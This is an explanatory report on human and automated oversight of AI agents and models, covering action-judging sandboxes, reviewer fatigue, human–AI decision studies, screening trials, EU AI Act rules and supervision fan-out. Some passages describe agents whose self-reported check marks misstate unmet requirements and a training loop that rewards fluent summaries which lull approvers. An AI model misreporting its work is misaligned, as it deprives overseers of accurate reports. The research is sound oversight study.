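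In one task, the user asked for a database migration, and the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The judge blocked the command because of the lost data. The agent then backed up the database, ran only the migration script and finished safely.

Without the report, the same judge let harm through in 17.6 per cent of the hidden-damage tasks and wrongly blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe twins. With it, those figures were 7.8 and 1.0 per cent. When the judge predicted the effects instead of observing them, only 3.9 per cent of the tasks ended in harm, but it still blocked 61.8 per cent of the twins. Better evidence therefore reduced wrongful blocking far more than a stricter judge, or one that predicts effects, could.

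Caper adds little time or expense. The typical approval took 3.2 seconds, the sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command, and the judge cost about 2 cents per task. The larger limitation is that Caper can undo only what happens inside the sandbox, so an agent that has to change a remote service needs another safeguard. The researchers also did not test Caper against an attacker who adapts to it.

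The judge also has to be separate from the agent and act before the changes take effect. In another system, YoloFS, the agent gets a summary of its changes after each command and can undo them. Harm remained in 35.3 per cent of the hidden-damage tasks. On SABER, YoloFS did no better than no supervisor, because undoing a command doesn't take back a password that has already been sent.

### Giving people better evidence

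The studies of people are mostly about a person who returns to an agent's finished work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers have studied code review and permission prompts separately, and that little is known about whether people who are careful with one are careful with the other. The results of the studies of finished work may therefore not carry over to approvals of single actions, but they do test whether more evidence helps people as it helped Caper's judge.

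*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies by Microsoft researchers, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays a record of its steps. In the first study, people used the agent for several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In the most common error, the agent estimated a child's ticket price it couldn't find, and only half of the people affected noticed. Participants found the record long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

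The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of the steps, 52 per cent with a short text that cited its evidence, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list took the longest to use. Each format was tested on different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of these differences. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable.

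The third study was a controlled comparison with new participants. Each person judged four answers using the ordinary record and four using a new display that linked requirements and assumptions to the relevant steps and screenshots. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
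| Average time when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants found errors faster with the display, but they made only two more correct judgements out of 48, and they were more confident when they were wrong. With 12 participants, these estimates are all uncertain, and the data are compatible with no gain in speed and almost no rise in confidence. Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the display's effect. Still, a designer can't assume that a clearer display improves supervision. The display's green check marks came from the agent's own account, so they could appear beside requirements the agent had failed to meet. Caper's report, by contrast, records what the command did.

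Confidence was also a poor guide in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an October study of 36 people by researchers in Singapore and at MIT. Each participant completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the visible tests fail in two others, and had an error that the tests did not reveal in the remaining two. The instructions warned participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

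Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors with a recorded outcome, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced where the checking failed:

- In 6 of the 71 cases, people relied on the visible tests alone.
- In 23, they made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code.
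- In 5, they examined a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the error.
- In 5, they produced evidence of the error but did not understand it.
- In 4, they recognised the error but failed to fix it.

Most people checked, but they checked the wrong things. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up charges and refunds, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this error, but testing one charge with an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero.

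People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they found the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time went on repairs, so the figures don't show that five more minutes would have been enough to find the missed errors. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the errors and beginners fixed 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no difference.

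A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a task with failing tests, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The smaller group had only six people, so this is more a suggestion for further research than a finding. The tasks were also short, and success rates ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the error.

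### Whether agents wear down their supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with time. They reason that a supervisor must pay attention, understand what the agent is doing and know the work well enough to recognise a mistake, and that people keep these abilities by using them. Because the agent takes over the work that exercised these abilities and leaves the person long stretches of approving its actions, the person gradually becomes less able to supervise.

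The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness decline, which leaves the operator least prepared when the system most needs intervention. The operator must then handle rare and difficult cases with little practice.

Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents, which can create a feedback loop. If tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce confident summaries and smooth plans, which make careless approval even more likely. This can happen without any developer intending it, as long as approval counts as success even when nobody has examined the work.

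The best reply is that people adapt. Users learned how far to trust search engines, and may learn the same about agents. The October study gives this some support. The share of hidden errors that people fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent after they saw the results of their first three tasks. Familiarity with the tasks may explain part of the rise, but people also targeted their checks better.

Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts, and its user has to follow a long series of steps as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The October study partly supports them, since general experience with agents did not make people better at finding errors. People may adapt only if they learn how their decisions turned out, which ordinary approval prompts rarely show.

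There is less evidence of lasting harm than of inattention. Mitchell and colleagues draw on earlier automation research, users' own reports, and an initial study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Short experiments like those with Anthropic's testers and the October participants can show fatigue or habit, but not the loss of a skill over months. Measuring that loss would require testing the same supervisors repeatedly while some of them kept doing the work by hand.

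Automated review reduces fatigue but does not remove Bainbridge's problem. In auto mode, a person may be called back to decide after the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, when the agent has already tried and failed to find a safer way. They will have seen few of the earlier actions and may not know why the agent needs the one it now proposes. Caper's reports could also help here, because a person could read what a command did without reconstructing the whole session.

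To keep supervisors in practice, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own view before reading the agent's proposal, do some of the work without the agent, take breaks and exchange roles. Employers could also plant known errors among the agent's proposals, as Hsu and colleagues also suggest, and treat a miss as a sign that the reviewer needs rest or retraining. All of these measures take time away from the work the agent was meant to speed up. Monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that an employer could use the results to judge staff. Some early evidence suggests that people prefer systems without such safeguards, even when the safeguards make them less likely to accept a wrong answer.

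## Giving a person the final decision on a model's judgement

Hospitals, banks and public agencies often give a person the final decision on a model's judgement. A model reads a scan, scores a loan application or forecasts demand, and a radiologist, loan officer or manager can overrule it. The person's judgement then replaces the model's, so overruling the model helps only if the person is right. This differs from refusing an agent's command, which just stops the command from being carried out.

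Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases correctly, and a person working alone would answer 80 correctly. The person looks at the model's answers and changes 20 of them. The model was right in 14 of those cases and wrong in 6, so the number of correct answers is

90 − 14 + 6 = 82.

The person and the model together do better than the person alone but worse than the model alone, because the person's overrides cause a net loss of eight correct answers. The person corrected 6 of the model's 10 mistakes, which would look like good supervision to a manager who counted only the mistakes caught. When there are two possible answers, overruling the model helps only if more than half of the overrides are right, and in this example 30 per cent were. An organisation that records its overrides can work out this share once it learns how the cases turned out.

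### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the model alone, and the two together performed. Many experiments had several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons in all.

To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points lower.

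| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of people or model | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, where people alone did better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the model alone did better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Same, tasks that involve a decision | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

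The first two rows show why organisations can misjudge these systems. Models helped people, so a company that compares its staff with and without a model will see an improvement. But on average, a person and a model together did worse than the better of the two alone.

How well a person and a model did together depended most on which of them was better alone. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the model's output, and the researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the model. In one experiment, the model alone was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone were right about 55 per cent of the reviews, and using the model raised this to 69 per cent, still below the model's own score. They identified 81 per cent of the birds correctly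 alone and 90 per cent with the model.

Both tasks had room for improvement. If people and the model made errors independently, at least one of them would be right about 88 per cent of the time on the reviews and 95 per cent on the birds. The people who judged birds came close to that limit. Those who judged reviews would have done better by always accepting the model's answer.

The difference between decisions and creation is less certain. The gain on creative tasks rests on only 34 comparisons and could be zero, although it differs significantly from the loss on decisions. The researchers' explanation is that writing a text or making an image mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that a model does well, so each side can do what it is good at. In most of the decision tasks, the model and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between them. Only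 three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each side in advance. They showed a small average gain, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to tell a gain from a loss.

Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any one system. The researchers also compared the combination of people and model with whichever had done better alone, which they chose after seeing the results. In a small experiment the better one may have been partly lucky, which makes the combination look a little worse than it was. The averages leave out tasks that neither people nor the model could do alone.

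A newer analysis found the same pattern for generative models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for studies, read them and extract the numbers. By 26 October the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People and models together did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the model alone, so the second figure is based on a small part of the evidence.

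Combinations did better when people and the model divided the work between them. This is an association across studies, and other features of the experiments may explain it. The automated method also adds errors. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and a second agent from a different developer agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading. Most of its disagreements arose because it could not open the paper.

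### Whether people can learn when to overrule

Most people in these experiments had little chance to learn how good the model was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, first released in December 2025, re-examined the 74 papers in the original analysis. The typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Participants received that feedback in only 10 of the 74 papers.

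Studies with feedback tended to show a gain over the better of people or model (g = 0.12), and studies without it tended to show a loss (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the model also explained its answers, the gap was wider, with an average of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. The original analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, perhaps because it averaged these two situations together. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people can only learn which explanations to distrust if they see how cases turn out.

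Berger and colleagues call the evidence tentative. No study had varied only the feedback, and the group with both feedback and explanations contained only 24 comparisons. In three studies for which they had case-by-case data, participants learned to follow a better model over time when the task gave them useful signals, but not otherwise.

Feedback is also hard to arrange in many of the jobs where people supervise models. A radiologist who clears a scan may learn of a missed cancer two years later, if at all. A loan officer who refuses an application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, and so can go on refusing good applicants without noticing the error. The bank could approve a small random share of the applications it would normally refuse. It would lose money on some of these loans, but the officer and the model's developers would learn which applicants it would have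 been wrong to refuse.

### Sending only some cases to a person

In the example at the start, the person did most damage by changing answers that the model was very likely to have right. Suppose that the model instead decides 80 cases by itself and sends a person the 20 in which it is least confident. The model would have answered 12 of those correctly, and the person answers 16. The model gets 78 of the other 80 right, so the total is

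78 + 16 = 94.

That is better than the model alone, the person alone, or the person with a veto over every case, and it takes a fifth of the person's time. Chatrath and colleagues used the same method to compare agents that audit patient records.

How many cases to send to the person depends on where the person does better than the model. The table sorts the 100 cases into groups by the model's confidence. The person does equally well in every group.

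| Model's confidence | Cases | Model right | Person right | Total right if the person takes this group and every less confident one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20 | 12 | 16 | 94 |
| Second | 20 | 18 | 16 | 92 |
| Third | 20 | 20 | 16 | 88 |
| Fourth | 20 | 20 | 16 | 84 |
| Highest | 20 | 20 | 16 | 80 |

To draw up such a table, a designer needs past cases with known outcomes that played no part in training the model. People judge them without seeing the model's answers, and the designer then compares the two sides in each confidence group. Let m be the model's accuracy in a group, h the person's, L the loss from a wrong answer and c the cost of one review. Sending the group to a person pays if

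(h − m) · L > c.

In the lowest group h − m is 0.2, so a $20 review is worth its cost when a mistake costs more than $100. In the second group the person is less accurate than the model, so a review is not worth its cost however expensive mistakes are. The groups must be fairly large, because reliably telling 80 per cent accuracy from 90 per cent takes roughly 200 cases per group.

If one kind of mistake is much worse than another, the designer has to count them separately. If a bank loses $10,000 on a bad loan and $1,000 on a good one it turned away, it should send a person many more of the model's doubtful approvals than of its doubtful refusals.

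A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence. An overconfident model might report 95 per cent on cases it gets right only 60 per cent of the time, and a rule that sends a person every case below 80 per cent would miss those errors. If the scores are too high but still in the right order, the designer can correct this by sending the lowest fifth of cases, whatever their scores. If the order is no better than random, no threshold will work. Of 20 random cases, the person gets 16 right where the model would have got 18, so the total falls to 88 out of 100, below the 90 the model gets alone.

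**Cases that are hard for everyone.** The person is right in 80 per cent of all cases, but the cases that confuse the model may also confuse people, for example because a scan is blurred or an application is incomplete. If the person answered only 11 of the 20 correctly, the total would be 89. So h has to be measured on the cases that confuse the model, not taken from the person's general record.

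In the example, two of the model's ten errors are among the 80 confident cases that no person sees. These errors may be unlike anything in the training data, and their number can grow without anyone noticing. An organisation can have people check a random sample of the confident cases. If there are 8,000 confident cases, a 5 per cent sample is 400, and at the same error rate it would contain about 10 mistakes. If the sample suddenly contained 20, someone should look for the cause.

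**A change in the model.** *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a program that scores mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening, from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version to 93.5 per cent. Both versions gave it to about 45 per cent of the cancers found between screenings. This update improved the scores, but a hospital that keeps its old threshold after an update can't know in advance whether the scores will improve. It also can't know in advance how well a program will perform when it moves there from another hospital. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports an average accuracy score of about 0.89 for such programs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but estimates that the score in a new setting could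 range from 0.73 to 0.96.

People who see the model's answer before making their own decision no longer judge independently, and their accuracy in the designer's test may not carry over to daily work. The medical trials show how large this effect can be.

### Doctors, models and both together

*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews trials in which doctors worked with and without a model. In one, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written descriptions of difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources scored a median of 76 per cent on a test of diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to 8 points. GPT-4 alone scored 92.

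This result resembles the one for hotel reviews but is more extreme, since the doctors had access to a model that was much better at diagnosis and gained almost nothing from it. Nobody tested why, but the researchers suggested that doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it.

Newer trials are more favourable to the combination. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors with a model's help had the right diagnosis among their top three in 105 of 140 consultations (75 per cent), compared with 78 of 120 (65 per cent) without it. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, ordinary advice from a model raised accuracy by 5.0 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 11.8, and the form of the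 advice made a large difference. All of these trials used written or simulated cases, so they show little about what happens to patients.

Wrong advice can do more harm than right advice does good. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

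| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept, and no real patient depended on the ratings. The figures therefore show that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

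A model can also mislead the people checking it by not raising an alarm. In a small test, ten breast-screening readers from England's National Health Service (NHS) judged 60 sets of images with and without a model's prompts. Using the prompts reduced the readers' median detection rate for cancers that the model had missed from 71 per cent to 39 per cent.

Doctors may also lose skill when they work with a model for a long time. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced a program to point out growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without the program, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients during the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent during the three months after. This is more direct evidence of lost skill than Mitchell and colleagues had for supervisors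 of agents. But the researchers only compared two periods, and differences in the patients or the season may explain some of the fall.

Sánchez suggests why models have helped more with images than with diagnosis. A doctor can check a spot that a program marks on an image at a glance, but checking a diagnosis that a model proposes in fluent prose takes nearly the same reasoning as making it. No trial has tested this, but it fits the general rule that a check is worth having when it takes much less effort than the work itself.

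### Letting a model decide how many radiologists read a scan

The best evidence from real patients comes from breast screening, where the model does not propose an answer for a person to accept or reject. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Two readings find more cancers than one but need many specialists. According to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the United Kingdom is 30 per cent short of clinical radiologists, and the shortage is expected to reach 40 per cent by 2028.

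In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), a program decided how many radiologists would read each examination. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

1. The program gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations receive each score.
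2. One radiologist reads examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marks suspicious areas. The radiologist reads the images first without the marks and then with them.
4. The radiologists decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. They have instructions to call back the 1 per cent with the highest risk unless the alarm is obviously false.

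The scores work well for dividing attention because cancer is rare and the program gives most cancers high scores. Earlier studies had found 87 to 90 per cent of screen-detected cancers in the top tenth of scores, along with about 45 per cent of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. If those shares held in the trial's population, about 5 per cent of the women in the top tenth had cancer, against about 0.2 per cent of the rest, for whom a second reading would rarely find any.

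Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to this procedure or to the usual two readings. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the number of cancers found and the radiologists' workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the interval cancers after two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

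| Outcome | Program allots the readings | Two readings for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

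The radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings and without more false alarms. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept at most 20 per cent more interval cancers in exchange for the reduced workload. They observed 12 per cent fewer, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The new procedure therefore stayed within the limit, but the trial doesn't prove that it reduces interval cancers.

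Finding the extra cancers did not necessarily help every woman. The program's group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If all 76 had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers would have fallen by much more. Most of them would probably have appeared later, so finding them early helps, but some might never have appeared, and treating those is unnecessary. The higher sensitivity does not distinguish between the two kinds, because sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises with either. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary treatment.

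The trial also had no group in which the program decided alone, so it can't show what the radiologists added. It took place in one region, with one program and 16 radiologists, most of them highly experienced. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to use the procedure.

Other designs leave the person out of some cases. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes programs that clear the lowest-risk 20 to 70 per cent of mammograms, depending on the study, without any reader. Some programs also call back the women at highest risk automatically, so radiologists read only the mammograms in between. For chest X-rays, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that programs could clear 42.3 per cent of images on average while catching 97.8 per cent of the abnormal ones. If 20,000 of 100,000 X-rays were abnormal, a program this accurate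 would miss 440. Radiologists might miss more, since their sensitivity ranges from 53.6 to 95.5 per cent depending on their experience and the disease. But they would miss different ones, and a hospital has to decide whether it can defend clearing a sick patient whose image no doctor looked at.

### Why people may want a human final word anyway

The figures so far measure how many answers are right, but there are also reasons other than accuracy for leaving the decision to a person.

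A patient or borrower may want somebody to answer for a decision, and unlike a program, a doctor can lose their licence. But Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. He cites a report that the body handling negligence claims against England's health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. One suggested safeguard is for doctors to record why they accepted or rejected the model's advice, with a reason other than "the model recommended it". These records would also give an organisation the data on overrides it needs to judge whether its reviewers are helping.

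**Appeal.** A refused applicant may have facts that the model never received, such as a hospital stay that explains three missed payments. Someone must be able to consider those facts and change the result. This is a strong reason for a person to review contested cases, but not for a person to decide every case first. A bank could let a model decide and give staff the time to hear appeals and the authority to overturn decisions. It would have to tell applicants how to appeal, since those who most need help may be least likely to ask for it.

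**Unusual and costly cases.** A person with a lower average score may still prevent the worst errors, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as a reason to keep people in such work as radiology and bail decisions. Take the first example with 1,000 cases. The model makes 100 mistakes, and the person with the final word makes 180. Suppose an ordinary mistake costs $1,000, but two of the model's mistakes would cost $100,000 each and the person catches both. Then

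- model alone: 98 × $1,000 + 2 × $100,000 = $298,000
- person decides: 180 × $1,000 = $180,000

The person is worth having, despite the 80 extra mistakes, if each of the two disasters would cost more than $41,000. But this calculation assumes that people catch the disasters. They may not, because the NHS readers found fewer of the missed cancers with the model than without it. A designer should test this assumption with planted cases. If the disasters have something in common, such as a large loan or a rare disease, sending only cases with that feature to a person is cheaper still.

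A model can accurately predict something other than what its users care about. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future medical spending as a stand-in for illness. Because hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. In a simulation, selecting patients by a direct measure of illness raised the share who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

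People need to decide what a model should predict. But a doctor who sees one patient at a time could not have noticed this bias, even with the power to overrule every score. The same is true of a model that simply works badly. A program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, ran in hundreds of American hospitals before outside researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases and that 88 per cent of its alarms were false. In both examples the remedy was an audit of thousands of cases, and giving a doctor the final say over single cases can't replace such an audit.

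### Laws that rely on a human overseer

Many laws and government policies nevertheless treat the person who reviews a decision as the main protection. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that the evidence suggests people can't notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes as these policies require. When this oversight fails, he argues, the policy makes a faulty or unjust algorithm look acceptable, and the agency and its supplier can blame the official who approved the result.

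Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a given decision, and to show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, before using it. The public could then review and reject the plan. MASAI is evidence of this kind, because the researchers compared the whole procedure, including the radiologists, with the one it was to replace. Few agencies could afford a trial of 100,000 people, but most could have staff judge several hundred past cases with and without the model.

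Green's criticism is weaker against the argument from appeal. A person who hears a complaint has new information and a reason to doubt the result, while a reviewer of routine cases has neither. If a law dropped the human reviewer, an agency might also use the same faulty algorithm with nobody in a position to object. Green answers that the agency should have to prove its case before it uses the algorithm, so there is a third option besides a weak overseer and no overseer.

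The European Union's AI Act relies partly on human oversight. Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include those that assess a person's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In proportion to the risk and the situation, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
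- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features, the article generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

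Article 14 answers part of Green's objection, since it names over-reliance as a danger and places duties on the developer as well as on the person overseeing the system. But it does not require anyone to show that overseers catch errors, and awareness of the danger may not be enough. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. Because the trial had no group of untrained doctors, it can't show whether the course helped, only that it did not remove the problem. Article 14 also doesn't require a person to decide every case. A lender could let a model settle the clear applications and send the doubtful ones to staff, provided that staff can monitor the system, reverse its results and stop it. Other laws may restrict fully automated decisions.

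These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that took effect on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). High-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation has until 2 August 2028.

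## How many components one person can supervise

A lender that sends its doubtful applications to staff can decide them only as fast as the staff can read them. The same limit applies wherever a person must spend time on each piece of a component's work. If every change by a coding agent needs 15 minutes of review, one reviewer can review at most four changes an hour, whether one agent writes them or fifty. Once the reviewer is fully occupied, a faster agent only makes the queue longer.

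Review time also limits the gain over working by hand. A programmer who needs an hour to write a change and 15 minutes to review an agent's version can produce at most four times as many changes with agents as without. If the review takes 45 minutes, the programmer can produce at most a third more.

### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study people controlling several robots call the number of robots one person can manage the fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a military robot swarm, gives a definition that Olsen and Goodrich proposed in 2003:

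fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

NT, the neglect time, is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. IT, the interaction time, is how long each contact with a robot takes. The 1 stands for the robot the person is attending to while the others run.

If an agent runs for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person can supervise 30/5 + 1 = 7 such agents, a number called the fan-out. If the person must also read the agent's work, and each contact takes 15 minutes, the fan-out is 30/15 + 1 = 3. The person handles 12 contacts an hour in the first case and four in the second. If the agent becomes twice as fast and needs attention after 15 minutes, the fan-out with 5-minute contacts drops from seven to four, but the person still handles 12 contacts an hour. A high fan-out may therefore just reflect slow agents.

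Benchmarks do not measure neglect time. Researchers often describe an agent by the length of the tasks it completes with 50% success, measured by how long those tasks take a human. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that this is not how long the agent can safely run unattended. An agent that does four hours of human work in 20 minutes, and gets it wrong half the time, needs checking after 20 minutes.

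Measured and estimated fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, varies with the robot and the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) recounts a simulated search task in which the benefit of adding robots tailed off after about eight. For a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a calculated fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan its own route through the task and 1.66 for one that could not. *FleetScape* (2026), which tests a display for supervising drones, estimates a fan-out of 9 to 12 from pilot-study timings. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and the average contact took 22 to 28 seconds. Half of the contacts were 5-second take-offs, and the rest took 38 or 51 seconds.

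### Why the real number is lower

The formula assumes that each agent needs help just as the person finishes with the last one. In practice, several agents may stop at once, and at other times the person has nothing to do. The table shows a standard queueing calculation for agents that run for an average of 30 minutes and need an average of 5 minutes of attention, with both times varying at random.

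| Agents per person | Contacts per hour | Average wait for the person | Share of time the person is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.7 | 4 minutes | 64% |
| 7 | 9.8 | 8 minutes | 81% |
| 10 | 11.5 | 17 minutes | 96% |

With seven agents, the person handles 9.8 contacts an hour instead of 12. With ten, the person handles close to 12, but each agent is stopped 43 per cent of the time, and the person has almost no time to rest or think. A designer can accept this if an idle agent costs a few cents, but not if the agent is a car blocking a street.

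Switching between tasks also takes time. If the person needs two minutes to recall what each agent was doing, a five-minute contact takes seven. The fan-out falls from seven to about five, and the maximum falls from 12 contacts an hour to fewer than nine.

Supervising several robots at once may also save a person a lot of time with only a small loss in quality. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided four robots at once as they reached for objects among obstacles. Twenty scenes took at most 25 minutes of the person's time instead of 100, but planning took slightly longer and the robots succeeded slightly less often.

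*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from tests with single robots that ten robots learning manual tasks would occupy one operator for 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts arrive at once. If the robots' problems were independent, two or more of the ten would need help at the same moment only about 4 per cent of the time, even at the highest average. But if one problem affects all ten, such as a failure of the lights, they may all need help at once.

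### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the largest test so far of one person supporting many machines. California's April 2026 rules, set out in the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers. An assistant gives information or advice to a car that meets a situation it cannot manage, while a driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. An assistant who answers a question in seconds can serve dozens of cars, but a remote driver can handle only one at a time.

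In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and five others replied that their staff advise and do not drive. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training. Tesla lets its staff take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

Remote advice can be delayed, within limits. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Advice can also be wrong. All seven companies said that their vehicles would reject dangerous suggestions, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information.

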